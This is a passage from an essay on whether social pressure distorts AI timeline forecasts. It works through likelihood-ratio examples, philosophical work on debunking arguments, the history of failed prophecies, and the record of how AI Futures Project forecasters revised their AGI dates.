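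Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that members have no other support for the belief. A belief without support can still be true. The philosopher John Pollock's standard example is an object that looks red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes your reason to think it is red, without giving you a reason to think it is white.

### Lewis's bank balance

Someone who concludes from the lamp that the object is *not* red commits the *genetic fallacy*, which is judging a claim solely by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreaming is an unreliable way to find the shape of a molecule, but other chemists tested the idea and it held up.

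Some readers accused Valentine of a related habit, Bulverism, which means explaining why someone is wrong before showing that they are. C. S. Lewis coined the word in the 1940s after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver. In Lewis's story, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father insist that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man, and Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone again.

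In Lewis's own example, he does his accounts and decides that he has plenty of money in the bank. Anyone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sums. His psychology matters only if the sums are wrong, in which case it may help explain the mistake. A reader's comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes a later part of the essay, where Lewis says that all beliefs have causes and that a reason is a special kind of cause. He says Bulverists claim to have reasons for their own beliefs but treat their opponents' beliefs as having only causes.

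This is good advice for anyone who can see the accounts. A person who can't has only Lewis's word, and would want to know if he earned a bonus for reporting a large balance. Most people who hear about AI timelines are in that position. They can't check the forecast, so they rely on the forecaster. They can reasonably ask about motives, as long as they conclude only that the forecaster's word is weaker evidence. Lewis's rule is harder to follow even for experts, because AI timelines have no agreed calculation to check.

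### What the consensus was worth

Likelihood ratios show how much a successful debunking argument takes away. Suppose someone starts at even odds on AGI arriving within ten years. They study the direct evidence and judge it four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, which takes them to 4 to 1, or 80%. They then learn that nearly everyone in the movement agrees. They think this consensus would form with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. That is a ratio of 9, so their odds become 36 to 1, or about 97%. (The 9 must cover only what the consensus adds to evidence they have already seen, or they will be double counting.)

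Now they learn that social pressure would have produced the same consensus with probability 0.8 even if the claim were false. The ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which lowers the odds to 4.5 to 1 and their confidence to about 82%. The consensus is now very weak evidence, but the direct evidence is as strong as before.

The same discovery should lower confidence much more, from 90% to 53%, for someone who had only the consensus to go on. But neither person should end up less confident than if they had never heard of the consensus, because ordinary pressure to agree only makes agreement uninformative. The consensus would count against short timelines only if it were more probable when AGI is far off than when it is near. That could happen if, for example, people stopped talking about AGI once they knew how to build it.

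Merely suspecting social pressure also weakens the evidence a lot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the consensus formed under pressure. Its probability if the claim is false is then the average of 0.8 and 0.1, or 0.45, and the ratio falls from 9 to 2. Even a 10% chance of pressure cuts the ratio to about 5. The consensus was strong evidence only because it seemed so unlikely to form if the claim was false, and a small chance of pressure makes it considerably more likely to form even then.

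All of this depends on the figure of 0.8, which nobody has measured. If pressure would produce a false consensus with probability 0.3, the ratio is 3 and the person should still be 92% confident. Evidence that pressure exists doesn't establish whether 0.3 or 0.8 is closer to the true probability.

### Oxford, Harvard and pet therapy

In these calculations the person knows how good their direct evidence is, but philosophers have mostly worried about cases where the person doesn't. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less because Europe sounded exciting. He later noticed that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, between statements that are true by definition and those that are true because of how the world is, while people who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups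 knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that he accepted the distinction apparently because he had gone to Oxford.

The same thing could happen with timelines. A student might choose on a whim between an AI safety fellowship in Berkeley and an economics doctorate. They would read many of the same papers in either place, but might leave the fellowship expecting AGI in 2030 or the doctorate expecting it in 2060.

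White thinks Cohen's real problem is disagreement. Intelligent people with the same arguments reject what he accepts, and this would be just as worrying if he had never thought about why. White also considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but would have produced students who rejected the distinction if it had any. Cohen should still worry, but White thinks this is because capable people would have disagreed with him. If White is right, a member who already knows that good economists expect later dates would learn little more from hearing about social pressure.

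In *Irrelevant Influences*, the philosopher Katia Vavova (2016) replies that disagreement is only one kind of evidence that you have made a mistake. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but finding out should still make you less confident. Her view fits timelines better, because you can't tell from disagreement alone who has gone wrong, and knowing how a belief spread can help you decide which side to discount. Suppose that Quine, the leading critic of the distinction at Harvard, was very charismatic, while Ayer at Oxford was dull. Cohen could then conclude that Harvard's students were more likely to have just followed their teacher, and he could reasonably keep his belief.

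Vavova's main example is an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, then read some data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. You find the data overwhelming and buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email you that they hid subliminal cues in the video for half of the participants, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data compelling. They can't tell you which half you were in.

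You can't reply that the data *were* compelling and so you were lucky enough to be in the other half, because the email calls your reading of the data into question. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought people could respond to worries about their upbringing in roughly this way, by counting themselves lucky that it led them to the truth. Vavova points out that someone could say the same after learning that a hypnotist had made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine.

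Vavova proposes that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it. This is less demanding than requiring independent proof that you are reliable, which White had warned would lead to general scepticism, since nobody can check all their beliefs at once without relying on any of them. Under Vavova's rule, you should revise a belief if you have good reason to think social bias is probable, not merely possible.

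Some philosophers think Cohen needn't worry because the same evidence can sometimes justify more than one conclusion. That may well be true of the evidence on AI timelines. But a forecaster who distrusts short trends in every other field and then relies on one about AI has still made a mistake by their own standards.

Vavova doesn't put numbers on her example, but suppose an unprimed participant would find the data compelling with probability 0.8 if pet therapy works and 0.2 if it doesn't, a ratio of 4. A primed participant would find them compelling either way. A participant with a 50% chance of having been primed would then find them compelling with probability 0.9 if the therapy works and 0.6 if it doesn't, a ratio of 1.5. If that participant started at even odds, taking the possible priming into account should lower their confidence that the therapy works from 80% to 60%.

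The answer is lower than 65%, the midpoint between 80% and 50%, because your own reaction is evidence about whether you were primed. Primed participants always find the data compelling, while unprimed ones do so only half the time, so being convinced raises the chance that you were primed from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a member of the movement who finds the case for early AGI overwhelming, and who has good reason to suspect that people around them would find it overwhelming whether or not it was sound, should take the strength of their own conviction as a small warning that social pressure may have shaped it.

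### When pressure has reached the evidence

Social pressure can affect direct evidence in at least three ways. It can affect what people measure and publish. Suppose that researchers can study five trends in AI, and that each looks fast with probability 0.8 if AGI is near and 0.2 if it isn't. If they pick one in advance and it looks fast, the ratio is 4. If they study all five and publish only a fast one, the chance that they have something to publish is nearly 100% if AGI is near, and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% if it isn't. The ratio is then about 1.5. Each published graph can be accurate while the collection is badly misleading. (This assumes that the trends are independent. If they tend to speed up and slow down together, picking the best one misleads people less.)

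People can also read the same result differently. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate as strong evidence that AI would soon beat experts at nearly everything, while Tadepalli thought it was mainly about AI research. Either of them might read it differently if they were around different people. METR isn't entirely outside the movement either, since it began as part of the research organisation that Paul Christiano founded. But a reader who suspects METR of favouring dramatic results can take the bottom of its range, 1.3 times the historical rate, and still conclude that progress has sped up.

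Small changes to a model's inputs can combine into a larger change in its forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI needs 12 more doublings of some ability at six months each, which would take six years. Ten doublings at five months each would be nearly as easy to defend, and would take four years and two months. Each input is about 17% lower, and the forecast is 31% shorter. An auditor who followed Lewis's advice and checked the multiplication would find nothing wrong with either forecast.

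Forecasters may bias their inputs unintentionally through their choice of when to stop checking. They are likely to recheck a model that gives an absurd date but publish one that gives the date they expected. If so, the mistakes that survive will tend to favour the expected date. That would fit the errors that titotal and Johnson found in the *AI 2027* model, which together had made one version's median more than two years too early. It would also fit Cotra's report, which underestimated algorithmic progress and gave 2050, a date that seemed sensible to many people at the time. But both cases are also compatible with bad luck, and critics who dislike a date look for the errors that produced it.

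If there is an even chance that pressure has affected the direct evidence as thoroughly as the priming did, the ratio for that evidence falls from 4 to 1.5. Combined with the discounted consensus, this gives odds of 1.5 × 1.125, or about 1.7 to 1, so the person who had reached 97% is now at 63%. This figure is rough, since the same pressure might be behind both problems, but it is far below 97% and still somewhat above the 50% they started with.

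### A later date or a wider range

A forecaster who accepts that social pressure has probably distorted their evidence still has to decide how to adjust their forecast. Vavova observes that you generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it affected you. If pressure made the forecast too early, the forecaster should move the median later. If it made the forecast unreliable in no particular direction, they should keep the median and widen the range.

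Suppose a forecast centres on ten years from now, with a standard deviation of four years, and social distortion adds an error of its own. If the two errors are independent, the corrected forecast has:

centre = original centre + average distortion

spread = √(original spread² + spread of the distortion²)

If the distortion is as likely to be early as late, with a spread of three years, the centre stays at ten and the spread grows to √(16 + 9) = 5. If it also pulls dates two years early on average, the centre moves to twelve. With bell curves, which are simpler than real timelines but good enough here, this gives:

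| Forecast | Median | Within 4 years | Within 10 years | More than 18 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 years | 7% | 50% | 2% |
| Distortion in an unknown direction | 10 years | 12% | 50% | 5% |
| Distortion toward early dates | 12 years | 5% | 34% | 12% |

In the middle row, the chance of AGI within four years has gone up. A critic who shows that the movement's methods are unreliable, but not which way they are biased, gives people reason to take both 2030 and 2050 more seriously. To argue for later dates, critics need evidence of a bias toward early ones, such as slow trends that researchers found and didn't publish, or assumptions that forecasters revisited only when the answer looked too late.

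The right correction depends on the mechanism. When everyone relies on the same few measurements, they share the same errors, which could make their forecasts too early or too late, so the range should widen. Demski's estimates also suggest a wide range, since they swung between decades and single-digit years depending on his company. The extra attention that dramatic forecasts get pushes belief toward shorter timelines. Someone whose forecast is an average of whatever they happen to have read should therefore move it later, but someone who built a model from published data has much less to correct.

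Sometimes a person can't tell how large the distortion is, or whether there was any. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls some of these "gray cases", where learning about a belief's origin is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. It can still give the person a reason to address the worry. A member who learned about timelines entirely from friends might keep their estimate for now and spend a weekend reading the best sceptical work they can find.

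### The same test for sceptics

A debunking argument works equally well against people who think AGI is far away. In a university department in 2019 where nearly everyone dismissed early AGI, for example, researchers who disagreed would have risked looking foolish. The majority may have been right, but the department might well have agreed on late dates whatever the evidence. Its consensus should therefore count for less, as the movement's should, but the social pressure doesn't weaken its arguments about what AI systems couldn't do.

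People go wrong when they apply the test to only one side. Suppose a listener starts at even odds on early AGI. The movement's consensus seems nine times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and the department's seems nine times as probable if the claim is false. The two cancel, and the listener stays at 50%. If social pressure cuts both ratios to 1.125, they still cancel. But a listener who discounts only the movement ends up at 11%, and one who discounts only the department ends up at 89%. The listener can therefore reach either answer by choosing which group to distrust, without learning anything about AI.

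People tend to choose badly when they decide which bias explains a belief. In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Scott Alexander describes a study that showed partisans a video about Israel and Palestine, which its makers had tried to keep neutral. Pro-Israel viewers thought it favoured the Palestinians, and pro-Palestinian viewers thought it favoured Israel. Alexander adds that you can always make up a new bias, such as "hidebound Luddite-ism", and that its name may just be a rude term for disagreeing with you. People often use "AI hype" and "AI denial" in this way.

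It isn't always clear who counts as biased. Alexander imagines a plumber and a teacher debating a pay cut for teachers. The teacher has more at stake but also knows more about teaching. An engineer at an AI company similarly has shares and access to unreleased models, while an economist has neither. People can call the engineer informed or biased depending on whether they like the forecast.

Alexander still thinks some accusations of bias are fair. One kind tells people something they didn't know, such as that a drug company ran the trial of its own drug. Members already know that they have friends who worry about AI, so reminding them adds nothing. Evan Gaensbauer's discovery that a dozen people were largely repeating one man's prediction was new information. Alexander also accepts accusations that come with numbers, which is the best argument for surveys like Clarke's. Finally, he accepts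 accusations that point to a less biased source. Such a source is hard to find for timelines, because nearly everyone who knows enough to make a forecast has a reason to favour some answer, whether because of friends, an employer or a reputation.

Alexander thinks people do best when they look for their own biases. He suspects he is biased against communism because many communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads communist books and looks for good communist arguments. A reader of the essay suggested that those who insist on pointing out other people's biases should name a specific fact the person may have missed and say where to find it. Instead of "You only think that because you live in Berkeley," they would ask "Have you seen what happened to the median when they fixed the bugs?", which gives the person in Berkeley something to look into.

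### What an outsider can conclude

Someone who can't follow the technical arguments has to rely mostly on testimony, so what they already believed matters a lot. In the example above, suppose the consensus is the only evidence a person has. With a likelihood ratio of 9, it raises their belief from 10% to 50%, but once they discount it for social pressure, it raises their belief only to 11%.

They usually have a bit more evidence, because they can use current AI systems and compare them with those of a year ago, which requires no trust in anyone's forecast. This comparison shows more about progress so far than about what remains, but the systems' performance doesn't depend on what anyone's friends believe.

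Outsiders can also look for people who disagree with their own crowd. Suppose a professor whose colleagues laugh at early dates would predict one with probability 0.3 if AGI is near and 0.05 if it isn't. The prediction is then six times as likely if AGI is near, which makes it much stronger evidence than the agreement of a whole movement that would have agreed anyway. An outsider should find such people by asking a whole department, because among thousands of professors a few will always predict an early date whether or not AGI is near. The same reasoning applies to a member of the movement who expects AGI in 2060 and says so to friends who expect it sooner.

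Finally, outsiders can treat the movement as one source among several. Suppose its forecasters put 80% on AGI within ten years and equally capable people elsewhere put 20%. A listener who trusts both groups equally should say about 50%. If they then decide that social pressure makes the movement half as trustworthy as the others, they should give it one third of the weight, which lowers their estimate to 40%. To get down to 20%, they would have to ignore the movement completely, and suspicion about its motives doesn't justify that. A person at 40% should think AGI probably won't arrive within ten years, but should still have a plan in case it does.

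## Failed prophecies and moving forecast dates

Outsiders often compare the movement to religious groups that predicted the end of the world. Members expect an event within a few years that will destroy or transform humanity, and they believe that most people don't see it coming and that there is little time left to act. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine writes that some members doubt whether it is ethical to have children who may not grow up, and see no point in saving for retirement. His parents lived through many earlier scares. When they were young, people warned them that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation before the twenty-first century.

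Most of these features are weak evidence, because people who were right about a coming disaster would also feel hurried and stop saving for old age. The earlier scares are better evidence because they show that people often predict catastrophes that never happen, so an outsider who knows nothing else about AI should start out sceptical. But failed predictions about air and population are little help in predicting when a particular technology will arrive. It is more useful to compare how groups behave when a date passes or the evidence changes.

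### The flood of 1954

The best-known study of a failed prophecy is about Dorothy Martin, a housewife who lived near Chicago. In 1954 she said that aliens had told her a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter and several paid observers joined her group, posing as believers.

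*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that neither the saucers nor the flood came, and that Martin then received a message saying her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity now contacted the press and tried to win converts. The psychologists argued that people who have given up a lot for a belief, and who have fellow believers around them, may respond to its failure by recruiting others to reassure themselves. A year later, Festinger published the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the case helped to make famous. If the movement behaved in the same way, its members would become more certain after an uneventful 2027.

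But the group probably didn't behave like that. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) draws on the researchers' notes, from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers, and concludes that every major claim in the book is false. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, one of Martin's two most important followers, published her prophecy in a magazine in September and October and announced a book of her teachings. The observers also watched members work hard to convert five teenage boys.

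The psychologists interpreted similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, a cemetery-plot salesman came to the house and listened to Martin's ideas for over an hour, and the book treats his visit as part of a quiet period. On 18 December, an Air Force sergeant listened for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as an example of the group's new zeal, although the flood wasn't due for another three days.

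Riecken also helped cause what he was there to observe. The group revered him as "Brother Henry". When the saucers didn't come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out of the house. He returned declaring that his doubts were gone, and Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

Martin's followers soon drifted away. In 1955 she told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy.

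Some of the original account still stands. Kelly accepts that members kept up the belief for several days, and that Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from aliens. Ryan Whalen wrote in The Debrief that not everyone thinks Kelly's paper completely overturns the older account (quoted in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?*, 2025). The theory of cognitive dissonance also rests on many laboratory experiments, which Kelly's paper doesn't examine. A LessWrong thread, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, notes that Yudkowsky's essay on evaporative cooling used the book as a source. His argument that a group becomes more extreme when its moderates leave follows from simple arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on this example.

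Other groups also tended to suffer when their predictions failed. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Pentecostal group whose predicted apocalypse didn't come, and found neither lasting conviction nor a rush to convert people. A Baha'i group studied in 1983 lost members and enthusiasm. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates hurt recruitment, though the Witnesses have survived several of them. In 1985 the religious scholar Gordon Melton argued that failed prophecies usually strengthen a group, but Kelly says that two of Melton's five examples fell apart immediately. Groups that survive are easier to find and study, so a review of known cases will make survival look more common than it is.

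Critics therefore can't cite Martin's group as evidence that a missed date makes believers more confident. Judging by the other cases, if 2027 passed uneventfully, the movement would probably lose some members and some confidence, as we would also expect if its members were reasonable.

### A date that stays just ahead

Valentine expects that in 2028 people will admit that timelines are a little longer than they thought, but say that AGI is still just around the corner. This is a different criticism, and it doesn't require anyone to become more certain. A friend of his compared this pattern to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch forever.

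He also anticipates that if events don't follow *AI 2027*, members could excuse the forecast by saying that the scenario went viral and changed what happened. Martin's message about the cancelled flood was the same kind of excuse. Such an excuse can be true, but anyone who offers it should be able to estimate the size of the effect. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which is too little to explain a forecast that was wrong by a year.

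A receding date isn't necessarily a sign of bias, though. Suppose AGI depends on a breakthrough that has a 10% chance of happening in any year, provided it hasn't happened already. Statisticians call this a constant *hazard* of 0.1. The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after *t* years is 0.9 to the power *t*, which reaches one half when:

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years

At the start of 2020, someone who believed this would have had a median AGI arrival date in the second half of 2026. They would also have seen a 59% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive by the start of 2025. In that case, their median would have moved to the second half of 2031, and they would have been saying "about seven years" for five years without making a mistake.

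A forecaster who reasons perfectly can even move the date more than a year later for each year that passes. Suppose they think the yearly chance of AGI is equally likely to be 10% or 2%. Their median date is then 13.6 years away. Five years without AGI are more likely if the chance is 2%, so after those years they put only about 40% on the higher figure, and their median is 16.7 years away. The median date has moved about eight years later in five years.

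But a forecast of "about seven years" eventually becomes hard to defend if it keeps being repeated. With an annual hazard of 10%, the chance of going thirty years without AGI is only 4%, compared with 55% if the hazard is 2%. A critic who had heard the same forecast for thirty years could claim a likelihood ratio of about 13 in favour of the lower hazard, compared with only 1.5 after five years.

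This defence works best for people who think a breakthrough could come at any time. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely heavily on trends, and an event predicted from a trend should get closer as the trend continues. If their predicted date moves later, either AI has progressed more slowly than they expected or they have changed their minds about how much further it has to go.

### Asking about one date

A forecaster who gives probabilities for a fixed date is easier to judge. With a hazard of 10% a year, the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030 is 65% at the start of 2021, 41% at the start of 2026 and 10% at the start of 2030. Someone who says 65% in 2021 and still says 65% in 2026 must have seen evidence in the meantime that AGI was closer than they had thought.

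The probability falls for as long as AGI doesn't arrive, but the forecaster can't know in advance that it will fall. At the start of 2026 there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives that year, which would take the probability to 100%, and a 90% chance that it doesn't, which would take it to about 34%. The average is the present forecast:

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 34.4% = 41%

A rational forecaster who expects, on average, to give a higher probability next month should give it now. So someone who raises their probability of short timelines after every product launch should also lower it in the quiet periods.

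Medians don't follow this rule. The forecaster with a constant hazard can be 90% sure that next year's median will be a year later than this year's, so medians that keep moving in the same direction don't prove bias.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is a good example of reasoning about a fixed date. The length of software tasks that AI could complete had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days historically. Greenblatt still lowered the probability of fully automated AI research before 2028, because even faster progress had seemed quite likely and hadn't happened. Greenblatt also considered whether the same data should *raise* the chance of full automation by 2033, but decided that other evidence outweighed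 this argument. Someone who only followed the prevailing mood would be unlikely to treat the two dates separately.

### Measuring how much a mind should change

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test that requires only a record of someone's probabilities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. *Uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 0.25, when the probability is 50%, and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster:

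expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

People who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to an answer. To see why, suppose a probability changes from *p* to *q*. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows *p*, and the average of the possible values of *q* must also be *p*. The right-hand side therefore averages zero.

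Suppose someone's probability of AGI by a certain date goes from 0.3 to 0.5, back to 0.3, up to 0.6, back to 0.3, and then to 0 when the date passes. The movement is:

0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.35

The uncertainty fell from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to zero, so the expected movement was 0.21. This person's belief moved two thirds more than that.

The 0.21 is only an average, so a forecaster whose movement exceeds it is not necessarily easily swayed. If a forecaster at 30% learned the answer all at once, the movement would be 0.09 if the answer was no and 0.49 if it was yes. Weighted by their probabilities of 70% and 30%, these average 0.21, though neither is close to it. A rational forecaster who starts at 30% could have movement of 0.35 or more up to 60% of the time (0.21 / 0.35). By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, movement in a single record would have to reach about 2.5 before you could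 reject rational updating with 95% confidence.

A collection of records is much more informative than a single one. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. If a typical question has an expected movement of 0.21, reaching that total takes about fifteen questions with known answers.

Social pressure could make a person's forecasts move too much, if they adopt the mood of whoever they last spoke to, or too little, if they defend a date out of loyalty. A test of how much forecasts move could miss a steady drift toward early dates. You could detect that drift by checking whether the person's probabilities rise more than they fall, including the final change to 0 or 100% when the outcome is known.

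A bad result wouldn't prove that the cause was social, because people outside the movement also revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined over three thousand forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Forecasters who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so excess movement may be partly a personal trait. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that ordinary Americans do far worse when they predict their own wages, with movement equal to 518% of the fall in uncertainty.

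Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, offer one explanation. In experiments and in betting and financial markets, people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. News about AI consists mostly of weak evidence, such as a slightly better benchmark score or a confident interview, so anyone who follows it daily could revise their forecasts too much even without social pressure. A critic who blames the group would have to show that its members revise their forecasts more on AI questions than on other questions, or more than similar outsiders do on the same AI questions.

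Forecasters rarely publish enough probabilities to run the test, but Greenblatt has published some. In a 2026 Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. The movement is about 0.02, while the uncertainty rose by about 0.08. A forecaster who made many changes like this would fail the test, because rational forecasts don't keep returning toward 50%, but one such change may just mean that something surprising happened.

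### How the dates have moved

The best public record of changing AI timelines is Kokotajlo and Lifland's. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median AGI dates they gave up to January 2026. The April 2026 dates below come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which both forecasters moved their medians about a year and a half earlier.

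| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
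| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

They changed little in August 2026. In November, after METR's report, their whole team moved to a 35–65% chance of expert-beating AI before 2028.

Valentine's description fits part of this record. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and nearly five years away in January 2026. But it had been about ten years away in November 2020, and by late 2026 it was much less than five years away. Kokotajlo also moved his median past 2027 in February 2025, almost three years before the end of 2027, whereas Martin revised her prophecy only after the saucers failed to arrive.

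Both men moved their forecasts earlier several times in a row before first moving them later. Since a median tends to drift later when nothing happens, a run of earlier dates means that a forecaster either was surprised several times or responded too weakly to each surprise. Social pressure could also produce such a run, but Lifland had tried to correct for it. In 2021, when his median was 2060, he generally assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased toward short timelines or selected for them. By April 2025 his median was 2031. If his more recent forecasts are closer to the truth, correcting for the group's bias made his 2021 forecast less accurate.

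In 2025 the forecast dates moved later, and newspapers exaggerated the change. In January 2026 AI Futures Project complained about articles such as one in The Guardian headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Some compared 2027, the year the forecasters had thought most likely, with new medians or with results from a new model. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but measuring from 2027 would make the change seem like about three and a half.

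The forecasters had made this confusion more likely. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that they kept the scenario centred on 2027 because he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year, and because "it would be annoying to change". The post suggests treating it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

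The Metaculus crowd's date for general AI also moved much earlier. In 2020 the median was about fifty years away, and by late 2024 it was 2031, according to Benjamin Todd's March 2025 review of expert forecasts. But the crowd's membership changes, so its median can move without anyone changing their mind. For example, if people excited by ChatGPT joined the site to forecast general AI, that alone would have moved the date earlier.

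### Whether the question changed

Some of these changes may reflect different questions rather than different beliefs. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. AI Futures Project guessed medians of 2070 and 2050 from those figures (a constant yearly chance of parity would give about 2061 and 2047). In November 2020 his 2030 forecast was for the "point of no return", which could come before AGI. In November 2023 he was forecasting when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs.

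The fastest drop in the table, from 2050 to 2030 within a single year, therefore happened when the milestone changed. But the new milestone can't explain all of it, because in August 2021 he gave 2029 as the median for his AI timelines in general. Most of the drop probably came from a real change of mind during 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3.

Lifland's early forecasts are also hard to compare because they answer different questions. In 2020 he predicted on Metaculus that "weakly general AI" would arrive in 2041, and he thinks his date for AGI was probably later. His 2060 forecast a year later was for transformative AI, so he had not necessarily become more sceptical. The Metaculus crowd was answering another question, which requires a robot that can assemble a model car, while Kokotajlo and Lifland now forecast only cognitive work.

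The definitions are more consistent from 2025 onward, so changes in them can't explain much of the lengthening in 2025 or the shortening in 2026. The one relevant change came in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible. Before that, it was unclear whether their forecasts allowed for government intervention. A forecast that ignores delays from intervention should be earlier, and is harder to prove wrong because the forecasters can blame a missed date on a slowdown. It would help if they also published a forecast of what will actually happen.

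### Evidence or mood

The forecasters give technical reasons for most of the recent changes. In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast to a later date after correcting his model and considering evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved it later again that November because of early results from a new model. In April 2026, he and Kokotajlo moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because new AI systems could complete longer programming tasks than the two forecasters had expected. In November, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was the biggest single influence.

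They also admit to influences that are harder to check. Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He says he has forgotten why, but thinks it was at least partly because he was "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Those people may have given him good arguments that he no longer remembers.

Kokotajlo's colleagues have sometimes moved him toward later dates. When he changed his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he credited an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. He added that it probably convinced him because events such as a slowdown in pretraining had already shaped his intuitions. That August, he moved his forecast later again after talking to Greenblatt. In August 2026, he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when estimating how fast AI's usefulness to programmers was growing, which made his estimate slower.

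Mood could also affect a forecast through the inputs the forecaster chooses. In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace all of a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because he lowered the length of task such an AI would have to complete from three years to one, "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", a new Anthropic model. That removes about 1.6 doublings in task length. At his new estimate of four months per doubling, it would bring the date about six months closer, roughly a third of the total change. This is approximate because his forecasting model doesn't assume a steady pace. He may well have been right to be impressed, but his impression is much harder for a reader to check than the measured trend.

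AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to company researchers' continued predictions of early automation. This is reasonable, since if nobody at the companies expected early automation, that would be good evidence against it. But the researchers' opinions probably rest partly on the same evidence of faster progress, so the forecasters may have counted some of that evidence twice.

Forecasters can also change their minds without new evidence. Greenblatt called the 2026 guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they tended to change with further thought. In the LessWrong comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecaster who appears to be Greenblatt first described their views as between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at the numbers again, they decided their views were close to Lifland's, which moved their forecast slightly later. If people can change their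 minds this easily while working alone, a critic shouldn't attribute every unexplained change to the group's influence.

The timing of the changes is consistent with the forecasters following either the evidence or the mood. They moved their forecasts later when progress seemed slow in 2025 and earlier when it sped up in 2026, as they should have if they were responding to good evidence. But disappointing models also make people gloomy about AI progress, and impressive ones make them excited, so someone who followed only the mood would have changed direction at about the same times. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt also talk to one another, so their agreement on the direction is weaker evidence than it would be from strangers.

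The size of a forecast change is more revealing than its direction. Lifland and colleagues thought their new forecast was urgent, so they published it quickly, on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report. Most of their simple extrapolations suggested that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their main model gave February 2027 when they kept only the scenarios that matched METR's estimate. These methods aren't independent, because several use Anthropic's own figures and all assume that recent trends will continue. Still, the speed-up was greater than even the most aggressive of their August models had predicted, so a large change to their forecast was reasonable.

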